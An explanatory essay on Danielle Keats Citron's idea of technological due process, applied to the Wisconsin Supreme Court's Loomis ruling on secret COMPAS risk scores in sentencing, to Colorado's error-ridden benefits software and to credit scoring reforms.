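# Danielle Keats Citron on algorithmic risk scores in criminal sentencing

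## What is a COMPAS score, and what did the Wisconsin court decide?

Danielle Keats Citron is an American law professor who in 2008 proposed "technological due process", a set of safeguards for government decisions that software makes or shapes. On 13 July 2016, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret risk score when they sentence an offender. A risk score is a number or grade that estimates how likely people with a given record and characteristics are to offend again. Citron objected the same day, in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, that a defendant who can check his criminal history still struggles to challenge the overall score, because nobody on his side knows how much that history counts toward it.

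### How COMPAS produces a score

The score in the case came from COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a private company that now trades as Equivant, made the tool, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). Northpointe built it to help corrections department staff decide where to place offenders, how to supervise them and what treatment to offer. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it for statewide use in 2012.

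The software uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce a report in two parts. One part lists needs, such as housing, employment or treatment for substance abuse. The other part, the risk assessment, is a bar chart that rates pretrial risk, general recidivism (any new offence) and violent recidivism, each on a scale from one to ten.

COMPAS scores are ranks from one to ten. In its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe explains that the software computes a person's raw score and compares it with those of a "norm group" of other offenders, which the company has sorted from lowest to highest and divided into ten roughly equal parts. A person in the highest tenth gets a ten. A person with a four has about 30 per cent of the group below him and 60 per cent above. Northpointe calls one to four low, five to seven medium and eight to ten high. An eight therefore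 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of a new crime. The meaning of a score also depends on the norm group. If that group consisted of very violent offenders, someone with a low rank for violence could still be dangerous.

For violent recidivism, Northpointe prints the equation behind the raw score. With the weights numbered for clarity, it is:

violent risk = −(w₁ × current age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of non-compliance)

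The guide doesn't give the weights, but it does give an example of how much age matters. A man of 51, first arrested at 33, may rank in the top tenth for past violence and still score only three for future violence. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would score eight. Someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision, can score medium or high without any arrest for violence.

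Northpointe compares COMPAS to car insurance. An insurer charges a young man more because drivers like him have more accidents, without knowing whether he will have one. COMPAS likewise identifies groups in which more people reoffend, and Northpointe tells users that the score does not predict what an individual will do. The company expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about one case in ten and encourages them to override it when they do.

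### The case of Eric Loomis

In February 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he drove the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to the two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The other three, which covered reckless endangerment and the possession of guns, were dismissed but "read in", which meant the judge could still weigh them when choosing a sentence, up to the maximum of seventeen and a half years for the two admitted offences.

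The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a presentence report, the background report on a convicted person that a judge reads before sentencing. The attached COMPAS assessment showed high scores on all three risk measures. The report also included a warning from the Department of Corrections that nobody should use risk scores to decide how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in the sentence.

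Judge Horne also cited COMPAS at the hearing in August 2013, telling Loomis that it had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his history on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision, which is supervised release after confinement.

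Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and in January 2015 his side called a forensic psychologist, David Thompson. Loomis's lawyer, Michael Rosenberg (2015), later detailed the testimony in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*. Thompson did not object to a corrections department using COMPAS to sort people into risk categories and budget for them. But he said that a judge who sees the COMPAS bar chart may overestimate the risk that one person poses and lose sight of that person's circumstances. As an analogy, he said that even if 95 per cent of defendants who go to trial are found guilty, no court would skip the next defendant's trial because of a 95 per cent chance of conviction.

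Thompson also pointed out that Judge Horne could not tell whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The comparison group was probably a national mix. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report on Wisconsin's own assessments from 2012 and 2013, gives the "composite" group as the comparison until then, and Northpointe drew that group from prisons, jails, probation and parole across the country. Thompson testified that the recidivism bars depend only on age at first offence, current age and criminal history. Northpointe's guide lists more factors, so even the defence's expert seems to have had incomplete knowledge of the tool.

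The State called no witnesses. Horne denied the motion and said he would have imposed the same sentence even if the presentence report had never mentioned COMPAS.

### Three claims under due process

Loomis appealed on due process grounds. The US Constitution guarantees fair procedure, including notice and a chance to be heard, before the state takes a person's life, liberty or property. The court rejected all three of his claims.

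Loomis argued first that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not test the accuracy of a score whose formula Northpointe treats as a trade secret (business information that the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential). Two precedents seemed to support him. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court threw out a death sentence that a judge had based partly on material in a presentence report that the lawyers never saw. A plurality of the justices held that due process does not allow a death sentence to rest on information the defendant had no opportunity to deny or explain. In *State v. Skaff* (1989), Wisconsin's Court of Appeals applied the principle to lesser penalties. The trial judge had shown the report to the defence lawyer but refused to let the defendant read it. The appeals court thought this was wrong, since nobody is better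 placed than the defendant to notice errors or omissions in the report. Rosenberg argued that COMPAS put Loomis in the same position as a defendant who may read the recommended sentence but none of the findings behind it.

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, who wrote the court's opinion, found that the two precedents did not fully match Loomis's case, because in both the judge had information that the defendant lacked. Horne and Loomis had the same copy of the assessment. Loomis could see his scores and challenge them with other evidence. He could also check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the scores, which included twelve previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Bradley accepted that he could not review how COMPAS turned those answers into a score, but in her view the precedents did not require that he be able to.

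The remaining issue was the right to accurate information itself, which nobody disputed. Bradley turned to validation studies, which test whether a tool's scores match what people in a given population later did. New York had found the accuracy of COMPAS satisfactory, but other researchers had doubts, including some about race, and Wisconsin had not finished its own study. The court said it was in no position to judge the science, but it chose to make sure that sentencing judges heard about the doubts.

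Loomis's second claim was that a score built from group data denied him an individualised sentence. Bradley partly agreed, writing that there would be a due process problem if the score were the determinative factor. But she thought that a score considered alongside other evidence gave the judge a fuller picture of the defendant. She expected judges to disregard a score that did not fit the defendant, much as corrections staff are supposed to.

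The third claim was about gender, which Wisconsin judges may not use as a basis for a sentence. Loomis argued that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the State said it only compared men with men and women with women. The court could not settle the point because the formula was secret. Northpointe's 2012 guide fits the State's account better, at least for violent recidivism, because the equation has no term for gender and offenders are by default compared with a norm group of their own sex. Bradley decided the claim without resolving this dispute. Her reasoning was that men reoffend more often on average, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both sexes, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender. Loomis had not brought a claim under equal protection, the separate constitutional guarantee against unjustified discrimination, and the court did not consider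 one.

### What judges may do with a score

The court approved the use of COMPAS but limited it. A judge may treat the score as one relevant factor in deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison to an alternative, whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and what terms to set for probation, supervision, and responses to violations. A judge may not use the score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Bradley justified these limits on the ground that sentences serve purposes such as retribution and deterrence, which a forecast of reoffending was not designed to address.

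This distinction is harder to apply than it looks, because a judge who finds that a man cannot be supervised safely in the community is often deciding to send him to prison. Horne had mentioned the score in the same sentence in which he ruled out probation.

Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now set out those limits in writing, together with five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked the proprietary nature of COMPAS to prevent disclosure of how it weighs factors or determines scores.
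- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and fresh norms as populations change.
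- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the Department of Corrections to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court wanted the list kept up to date, so that a Wisconsin study, for example, would replace the warning that none existed.

Horne had seen none of these cautions in 2013, only the Department's warning. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because it read the record as showing that he had given the score "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer had also conceded at oral argument that he would not be contesting the same sentence if it had made no reference to COMPAS. But the court's finding relies heavily on Horne's own account of his reasoning, which he gave seventeen months after the sentencing, when the sentence was already under challenge. According to Rosenberg, the Court of Appeals had described the score as a factor Horne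 relied on, and had noted that the State had stopped arguing otherwise.

No justice dissented, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack was concerned that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She wrote that a judge may consider a COMPAS score, meaning observe it and weigh it with everything else, but may not rely on it for the sentence, because reliance would violate due process.

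Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have gone further and asked trial judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record each time they considered it. She also criticized her own court for refusing, without explanation and over her dissent, to accept a brief that Northpointe offered on the tool's history and accuracy. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides at oral argument how COMPAS works and got few answers, and she wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get."

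### The petition to the US Supreme Court

Loomis took the secrecy and gender questions to the US Supreme Court in October 2016 and added race, which he had told the Wisconsin court was not at issue. In March 2017 the justices invited the federal government to give its views, according to the chronology in SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. Such advice does not bind them but usually carries weight, as Amy Howe explained in SCOTUSblog's *Federal government files invitation briefs*.

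In *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, the government's lawyers, Wall, Blanco and colleagues, advised the Court in May not to hear the case. They read *Gardner* narrowly, pointing out that the controlling opinion was a concurrence that rested on the special need for reliability in death sentences. Even if *Gardner* applied beyond death sentences, they argued, it concerned hidden facts about the offender, and Loomis knew the facts that went into his score. They added that no undisclosed information had affected his sentence even in part, which is hard to reconcile with what Horne said at sentencing.

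Wall and colleagues conceded that a hidden method could at least create a scoring error or a flawed statistical approach that a defendant cannot effectively counter with other evidence. Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had avoided the problem by developing tools with public variables and weights. The lawyers also said a secret score might breach due process if a defendant is refused the facts that went into it, or if the score feeds a sentencing grid or sets a presumptive prison term. They called the use of gender a serious constitutional question but thought this was the wrong case to answer it, since nobody had established what COMPAS does with gender. If the State was right, comparing Loomis only with other men could have lowered his scores. Any error was probably harmless, because Horne had said the sentence would have been the same.

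On 26 June 2017 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the Wisconsin ruling in force in that state. The refusal set no precedent, so the constitutional questions remained open for other courts.

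## What does technological due process require?

Eight years before the *Loomis* ruling, Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software was undermining the legal procedures that keep American officials in check. Her main examples came from welfare rather than crime. By then every state had automated much of the running of its public benefits, such as food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

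### How programmers end up making rules

American law has long treated a decision about one person differently from a rule for everyone. If an agency acts against someone because of that person's own circumstances, due process requires notice and a hearing. In *Londoner v. City of Denver* (1908), the US Supreme Court applied this to property owners who faced a special tax because of their particular situations. Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, it found no right to a hearing over a tax that applied to all property owners, because giving everyone a direct say isn't practical. As a substitute, legislatures later required that agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before adopting it.

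Benefits software decides whether an individual applicant qualifies, using rules that programmers have translated from legal English into code. If they mistranslate a rule, Citron argues, they have in effect made a new one that applies to everyone in the system. Nobody outside the agency had a chance to comment on it, and the agency's own managers may not know it exists.

Bad translations happen because computer languages have a smaller vocabulary than English, few programmers know welfare law, and a yes-or-no question is easier to code than a judgement. Federal law at the time limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, but it had six exceptions, which referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Officials can also be at fault if they develop unofficial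 shortcuts that programmers then build into the system.

### Colorado's benefits system

The Colorado Benefits Management System went live statewide in September 2004, after a twenty-day pilot in a few counties. State programmers wrote the tables of eligibility rules, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. By April 2007, according to Citron, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. She drew on the state's notes about its corrections, which she got through a public records request.

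One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appear in neither federal nor state law. Others cut off benefits for pregnant women or stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems. Some rules wrongly granted benefits, such as one that let college students have food stamps even if they worked less than the twenty hours a week that federal law required. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5 per cent.

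Citron calls Colorado a worst case, but she thinks a less dramatic failure could be more dangerous because nobody would look for the illegal rules.

To show how this affects one person, Citron describes a hypothetical food stamp recipient, a sixty-year-old woman who lost her apartment, stayed with her sister for two weeks and now lives on the street. Federal law treats people as homeless even if they are staying temporarily in someone else's home, for up to ninety days, and homeless people can qualify for larger allotments. A caseworker enters the woman's details into a program, which also requires the worker to enter whether she is a "beggar". The real system included this question although no federal or state policy called for it. The program classifies her as not homeless, and the worker accepts the result.

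There are at least three possible explanations. The worker may have misunderstood the stay with the sister. The code may wrongly exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives. Or the answer to the "beggar" question may have counted against her, in which case she has lost money under a rule that no agency adopted. She should get a hearing if the problem is a wrong fact, and the public should have had a chance to comment if it is a new rule. She can't tell which procedure she needs because she can't see how the program reached its result.

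Colorado's notices were little help. Some said only "Eligibility Denied" and didn't explain whether the reason was income, living arrangements or something else. One family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. Caseworkers couldn't look up the reasons either, because the system kept no record (an "audit trail") of the facts and rules it applied in each decision.

### Why a human check may not help

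The Colorado system recommended a result, and a caseworker reviewed it and formally made the final decision. California and Texas had similar arrangements and similar problems. A 2007 audit of the Texas system found wrong food stamp decisions in four of six test cases. Citron calls all three systems "mixed", as opposed to fully automated systems, in which no person takes part.

Citron attributes the failure of human review to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. She cites studies in which people relied on automated decisions even when they suspected the machine was malfunctioning. She expects the problem to grow because people who think of their job as entering data have little reason to learn complicated rules that the computer already applies, and after some years they may no longer be able to spot a mistake. She concludes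 that there is "little meaningful difference" between a mixed system and a fully automated one, although she allows that this may not hold where the software doesn't suggest an answer.

Much of this research comes from aviation and engineering rather than welfare offices, and the Colorado evidence is too ambiguous to fully support her argument. Caseworkers there noticed errors and entered fictitious data to get round them, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. These workers knew the computer was wrong but lacked the power to correct it, so they don't seem to have trusted it too much. This still supports Citron's view that a human reviewer offers weak protection, but for a different reason, and training people to be more sceptical would not fix the problem.

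Appeals have a similar weakness. A person who loses Medicaid can demand a hearing before an impartial officer, but courts generally disqualify an officer only for reasons such as a personal connection or a financial stake. An officer who assumes that computers are right can therefore stay on the case.

### The cost of proving the computer wrong

An expert could counter an officer's faith in the computer by reading the code and explaining at the hearing where it went wrong. Courts decide whether due process requires an extra step like this using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the individual's interest, the accuracy gained by more procedure, and the government's interest, including cost. Citron thinks courts applying the test would usually reject the expert as too expensive, and that the test weighs the costs and benefits incorrectly.

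Suppose an expert would charge $100,000 to analyse the code, and the applicant stands to lose $2,000 in benefits. If a court looks only at her case, the analysis costs fifty times what it could save. But if the same faulty rule would take $2,000 from each of 1,000 people, the analysis prevents $2 million in wrongful losses at a cost of $100 per person.

In older due process cases, each hearing added to the expense. This was part of the reason the Supreme Court declined in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) to require full hearings for pupils facing short suspensions from school. With software, most of the expense comes once. After an expert finds the bad rule and a programmer corrects it, applying the correction to the next case costs almost nothing. Citron therefore wants courts to count the benefit across all the cases the program will decide, discounted to its present value.

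The argument is good, but it depends on there being an error to find. If the expert in the example had only a 5 per cent chance of finding the faulty rule, the expected saving would fall to $100,000, just enough to break even. The agency also has to act on what the expert finds. Colorado took about two years to fix the cancer rule after a newspaper reported on it.

Corrections also do not last forever, because the law changes. In a case study of the Colorado system, the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) points to H.R. 1, a 2025 federal law that made sweeping changes to who qualifies for food stamps and Medicaid. Every such change requires new code, which may introduce new errors. Colorado's record suggests that such a system is hard to fix. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Medicaid Correspondence* (2023) still found problems in the letters the system sends, and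 KUNC's *Colorado is among the nation's slowest to approve food assistance* (2024) described two decades of complaints from state workers.

Citron also considers the objection that a programming mistake is just an accident, for which people can sue afterwards. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), after prison staff lost a package an inmate had ordered by post. She answers that officials can't predict when a guard will lose a parcel, but they know that software has bugs, so they can provide safeguards in advance.

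### Citron's remedies

Audit trails come first because most of the other protections depend on them. Citron wants each system to record every small decision it makes on the way to a result, with the rule it applied, the facts it used and the name of the person who entered them. In the example of the homeless woman, the trail might show that the program ruled her out because she had stayed with a relative. She could then use her hearing to challenge the rule instead of arguing about the facts. Audit trails cost money when a contractor builds the system but little afterwards. Citron would make them compulsory so that contractors don't leave them out to save money.

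Two of her remedies deal with automation bias. Agencies should teach hearing officers that computer systems make mistakes and that people tend to overlook them. She cites research by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with such training were more likely to scrutinise an automated suggestion. Officers should also have to explain in writing, and in detail, how far they relied on the computer and which facts or findings they took from it. This forces them to look at the basis of the result and gives a court something to review. Citron sees both measures as modest. She would leave the computer's result in evidence and add a warning, whereas federal courts already keep unreliable expert testimony from juries out of concern that jurors will defer to anything that sounds scientific.

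Her other proposals are meant to catch bad rules before they harm anyone. Vendors should publish their source code, the instructions that programmers write, so that outsiders can compare it with the official policy. The federal government could require this when it pays for a state's system. Vendors may object that their code is a trade secret, but Citron points out that Colorado's own employees wrote the state's eligibility tables, so that objection did not apply there. She would allow exceptions for public safety, such as the list that bars suspected terrorists from flights. Publication alone would not achieve much, since most people can't read code, and a systems analyst told her that deciphering Colorado's would be slow and expensive even for experts. Advocacy groups would have to pay someone to do it.

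An agency can test its software without anyone reading the code. Independent policy experts write a large set of hypothetical cases, including unusual ones, and work out the correct result for each under the law. The agency then runs the cases through the software and investigates every mismatch. Citron wants this done before launch, during the rollout and after each change in policy, and she wants states to refuse any system that fails. A test case about a woman who had spent two weeks with her sister would have exposed the imagined rule about relatives. Citron suggests that agencies might keep the details of the tests confidential, because a vendor who knew the test cases could write code that handles them correctly but fails on others.

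She also proposes review boards where the public could comment on a system's design, and she advises agencies to be cautious about automating policies that have never gone through public comment.

### Decisions that should stay with people

Citron thinks some decisions shouldn't be automated at all, even with these safeguards, and she uses an old distinction between rules and standards to identify them. A speed limit of fifty miles an hour is a rule because it settles the outcome in advance, while a law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because someone has to judge the circumstances afterwards. Software can only apply rules, so automating a standard turns it into a rule. This often happens because automation is cheaper, not because anyone has decided that a rule would be better.

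She favours automation where consistency matters more than flexibility, or where human prejudice is a bigger danger than automation bias, but opposes automating decisions that call for discretion. Signs that a decision calls for discretion include a law under which an official "may" do something, a right to plead extenuating circumstances, or vague terms that require someone to balance conflicting aims. Florida's benefits system followed roughly this approach by leaving caseworkers to interview people and decide whether hardship justified extending their cash payments past the usual time limit.

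One objection to discretion is that it lets in the official's prejudices. Citron concedes that a biased official may harm one group more consistently than faulty code would, since coding errors tend to help some people and hurt others. She proposes that software structure the decision but leave it to the official. The program can list the factors to consider and require the official to record reasons and the weight given to each factor.

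Coglianese (2021) doubts that automation calls for new law on this scale. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, he argues that administrative law will not need a complete transformation, because responsible automation will advance the values it already serves. He worries more about a loss of human empathy. Citron has moved in the opposite direction. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) wrote that scholars had concentrated on how automation could respect existing commitments such as due process, and had missed a deeper problem. Agencies have their power because they are supposed to be expert and adaptable, and they undermine that justification when they hand their judgement to software. Calo and Citron would let agencies use such tools only where this strengthens the case for giving agencies power.

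### From benefit rules to predictive scores

The Colorado system was supposed to apply written law, so anyone who could see its rules could compare them with the statute. A predictive score can't be checked this way, because it rests on correlations between people's characteristics and what similar people have done, and no official text defines the right score. In *The Scored Society* (2014), Citron and Frank Pasquale, then her colleague at the University of Maryland's law school, adapted technological due process to predictive scoring. They mention scores for released prisoners in passing, but their case study is the credit score.

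Credit bureaus are private companies, so the constitutional guarantee of due process does not bind them as it binds a sentencing judge, who is a government official. Citron and Pasquale acknowledge this and say that they are proposing reforms, many of which would need legislation. They think the values behind due process should still apply, because a score can help cause what it predicts. A person with a low credit score pays more to borrow, which makes default more likely.

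They also argue that credit scores are partly arbitrary. In a study of 500,000 files, the three main bureaus' scores for the same consumer differed by at least 50 points in 29 per cent of cases, on a scale from 300 to 850. Some of that gap could come from bureaus holding different records on the same person, but a borrower can't check whether this is the reason because the formulas are trade secrets.

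Citron and Pasquale divide scoring into four stages and propose different rights for each. When a company gathers data, people should be able to see it, correct it and learn where it came from. The calculation that turns the data into a score should ideally be public, with closed review for genuine trade secrets. People should be told when the company passes their score to someone else. If a score affects something as important as a job, insurance or health care, the scoring system should need a licence and regular audits.

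Regulators would do most of the checking. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would get the data, the source code and the programmers' notes on which variables and correlations they had chosen. Its technologists would test the system on hypothetical people, much as in the 2008 proposal, but would look for arbitrary results and for patterns linked to race, nationality, sex or sexual orientation. They would test most systems twice a year. The FTC would then publish an assessment of the harms it found and recommend ways to reduce them.

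The audit trail has to change to record the correlations and inferences that produced a person's score, so that the person could dispute a mistaken one. If the company succeeded in keeping its formula from the public, a court could order everyone in the case to keep it confidential, or neutral experts could examine the trail on the person's behalf.

Citron and Pasquale also propose interactive modelling, which lets people change their details and see how the score would respond. They imagine a woman with a bill that is thirty days overdue. She could take out a payday loan at very high interest, or work overtime and pay in another forty days. The loan might be worth it if leaving the bill unpaid for sixty days would lower her score by 100 points, but she should wait if the drop would be only five. Canada already had a similar tool that showed would-be immigrants how learning French or getting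 a graduate degree would affect their chances. Credit formulas change too often for exact forecasts, but companies could show how a choice would have affected the score under older versions of the software. This would tell people how much a factor matters without revealing the whole formula.

The main objection to openness is that people will game a score once they know how it works. Citron and Pasquale are not entirely consistent on this. They first find too little evidence to take the worry seriously, since the facts behind a credit score are hard to fake, but later concede that some indicators would lose their value. If borrowers learned that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, those most desperate for a loan might be the first to arrange to have four. Citron and Pasquale reply that secrecy hides discrimination and prevents outsiders from building better scores. They see little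 sign that openness would reduce innovation, because lenders want to avoid defaults in any case.

Citron and Pasquale would let companies keep formulas from the public if the companies have evidence that disclosure does harm. Even then, they would give access to the FTC and to outside experts bound to confidentiality. Some scores are so well hidden that the people affected don't know they exist, so the FTC would first have to force companies to disclose those scores. Confidential review is a good answer to the objection that people would game a public formula, but the people being scored must still trust an expert about a formula they can't see.

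## Why did Citron think the Loomis ruling fell short?

Citron responded to the ruling in a Forbes column. This account of the column relies only on a three-paragraph excerpt carried by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS).

Citron concedes that Loomis and his lawyers "certainly had notice about the score", and notice is part of what due process guarantees. She also acknowledges why courts want scores, which are meant to give judges evidence in place of "ad hoc" gut decisions by people with limited minds and hidden biases. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had worried about such decisions since *State v. Gallion* (2004), when it told judges to be careful with conclusions about human nature that "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment".

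Citron argues that the ruling gave Loomis too little chance to be heard. The court said he could challenge the score by checking the criminal history behind it. Citron answers that this does little to help him, because no one, "crucially including the defense", knows how much that history counts toward the score.

She adds that the court did not acknowledge this difficulty, which is only partly fair. Bradley admitted that the weights were secret and required a warning about it, but she did not accept that the secrecy stops a defendant from challenging his score. "Any idea" is also a little strong. Northpointe's guide names the factors in the violence score, and its example of the 51-year-old shows that age can outweigh a violent past. The 2015 edition, which the court cited, describes the risk scores as based largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors such as criminal associates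 and drug use. A defendant can learn roughly which factors matter, but he can't work out how much a correction would change his score.

### What a correction is worth

Two invented formulas, neither taken from COMPAS, illustrate the problem. Suppose a man's file lists 12 arrests, 5 revocations (returns to custody for breaking the terms of his release) and a peer rating of 3, which measures how involved his friends are in crime. A score of 6 or more counts as high risk.

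Formula A = 0.5 × arrests + 0.2 × revocations

Formula B = 0.25 × arrests + 0.2 × revocations + 1 × peer rating

Formula A gives 6 + 1 = 7, and formula B gives 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. The man now proves that four of the arrests belong to somebody else, so the true number is 8.

| | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts as recorded | 7 (high) | 7 (high) |
| Arrests corrected from 12 to 8 | 5 (not high) | 6 (high) |
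| Peer rating corrected from 3 to 1 instead | 7 (high) | 5 (not high) |

Correcting the arrest record takes him out of the high-risk group under A but not under B, and correcting the peer rating does the reverse. A lawyer who sees only the score of 7 and the list of facts doesn't know whether to spend the time before sentencing on old arrest records or on witnesses who know the man's friends. Even if she proves the arrests wrong, she can't tell the judge whether "high risk" still applies.

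Part of this problem is easy to fix. Someone at the corrections department could enter 8 instead of 12 and print a new score without revealing any of the formula's weights. The court did not give defendants a right to this, and it would help only with wrong facts. A defendant who accepts every fact in his file would still need the formula to argue that an arrest without a conviction shouldn't add half a point, or that his friends shouldn't count at all.

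The weights also matter to the judge. Horne said later that the high COMPAS scores "reinforced" what he had already concluded from Loomis's history and the seriousness of the crime. Under formula A, the score consists entirely of arrests and revocations, so a judge who has already counted those against the defendant learns nothing new from a high score. Under formula B, three of the seven points come from somewhere else, so a high score adds a little information. A judge who doesn't know the weights can't tell whether the score adds anything to the facts he has already considered. The excerpt doesn't make this argument, but it follows from Citron's.

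Other critics saw the same gap. Bradley had said that Loomis could verify the facts "to the extent that" his assessment rested on them. In *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law student's article published that December, Freeman (2016) replied that neither Loomis nor the courts knew what that extent was.

### The court's safeguards and the 2008 remedies

The *Loomis* court adopted some of the programme Citron set out in *Technological Due Process*. The ruling and that paper overlap on warnings and on reasons, though Citron's excerpt does not compare them.

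In 2008 Citron described her own measures against automation bias as "cautionary instructions, not flat bans". The Loomis court also chose cautions over a ban. Loomis had argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, which federal courts use to keep unreliable expert evidence out of trials. The court didn't decide the point, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. Judges may therefore see the score, along with written cautions about COMPAS and its limits. But the cautions don't cover people's tendency to trust computers too much, which was the point of the training Citron proposed.

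Citron also asked officials to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer, whereas the Wisconsin Supreme Court asked judges to explain the factors other than the score that independently support the sentence. A judge who discusses the crime and the criminal record at length and mentions the score in one line meets the court's requirement, even if the score changed the sentence. Under Citron's rule, the judge would have to explain how the score affected the decision.

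Justice Abrahamson's proposal was closer to Citron's, since she wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She thought this would keep them up to date with the research and give appeals courts something to review. But judges still couldn't explain the tool's weights, because they don't know them.

The court required none of Citron's other main remedies, which were audit trails, open code and testing before use. Loomis got something like half an audit trail, because the 21 questions and answers recorded facts about him but not the rules that turned those facts into a score. They also covered only his criminal record. Wisconsin's full questionnaire has 137 questions, according to *AI and Human Rights*, a web page from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. Freeman notes that some of them ask people how strongly they agree with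 statements about their beliefs. Many of these answers may affect only the needs part of the report, but a defendant can't tell which ones raised his risk score.

The Loomis court warned about the code's secrecy but let the code stay secret. Citron had argued in 2008 that the public can't complain about faults it can't see, so officials face no pressure to fix them. She was writing about benefits software, and EPIC later applied her argument to risk scores.

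Citron and the court differed just as much over testing. Citron wanted states to refuse any system that had not passed its tests, while the court let judges use COMPAS before Wisconsin had finished a validation study. The court described California's experience, which suggests what a stricter rule might have meant. In 2007 two researchers found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners and could not recommend using it for individuals. In a larger study in 2010, the general recidivism scale reached 0.70, the conventional standard on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The violence scale did not reach that standard. If Wisconsin had required scales to meet it and got the same results, Judge Horne would have seen Loomis's general recidivism score but not his violence score.

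Citron also warned in 2008 that officials tend to correct secret algorithms for only one kind of mistake. They may study what went wrong if a terrorist gets past the software behind the "No Fly" list, but they probably won't if it flags a four-year-old. Sentencing has a similar imbalance. If a judge releases a man with a low score and he commits a crime, the error is obvious. But when a man with a high score goes to prison, nobody finds out whether he would have committed a crime if released.

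### A framework written for agencies

Citron designed these remedies for agencies that apply written rules to people who want benefits or licences. Courts do the sentencing, but an agency, the Department of Corrections, chose COMPAS and prepares the reports. It could demand audit trails, tests and disclosure before it signs a contract. The judge's role is roughly that of Citron's hearing officer, so her proposals on training and written reasons apply to judges too.

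Citron's argument about discretion is harder to apply to Loomis. Sentencing has all the signs that Citron lists for decisions that people should make. Judges choose within a range, defendants plead extenuating circumstances, and aims such as retribution and rehabilitation conflict. But Wisconsin didn't automate the decision. COMPAS produces a risk level, not a sentence, and the judge is free to disregard it. Citron's doubts about human review came from benefits systems that recommended the final result, whereas COMPAS didn't propose six years in prison for Loomis. Still, if the judge is deciding whether a man can live safely in the community, a "high risk" rating is close to an answer.

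Her argument about costs applies better here. The court did not apply the *Mathews* test to the secret formula, although the *Skaff* decision that Loomis relied on had cited *Mathews*. A defendant can lose years of liberty at sentencing, far more than the $2,000 in benefits in the earlier example. Disclosure should also cost less than analysing Colorado's code, because Northpointe already knows the weights. It could publish them once for every defendant in the state, though defendants would still need someone to interpret them. However, nobody had shown how many errors disclosure would prevent, and the company might charge the state more if it had to reveal the formula.

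### Replies to the objection

Bradley's main answer was that Loomis and the judge had the same report. That addresses the unfairness of a judge knowing something the defendant doesn't, but it doesn't help anyone check the score, because neither of them had the weights used to calculate it. Freeman argues that *Skaff* was about more than equal access, since the court objected that the defendant had no "means to ascertain whether there was any misinformation" in his report.

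That stretches the precedent, because *Skaff* was about mistakes that a defendant can spot in an account of his own life, and Loomis could look for those. A defendant has no special knowledge of how a formula should weigh arrests, and a statistician could judge that better. Bradley therefore had good reason to say that the older cases didn't settle the matter. But a new kind of evidence can be unfair in a way that the judges in those cases did not foresee, and Citron's objection doesn't depend on *Skaff*.

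The court also said that Loomis could use other evidence to show that his scores were wrong. A defendant might point to a steady job or a completed treatment programme, and a judge might well decide that the score doesn't fit him. But neither of them knows whether the score already accounts for the job. If it does, the prosecutor can answer that the defendant is high risk despite his job, but if it doesn't, the job is new information and should count for more.

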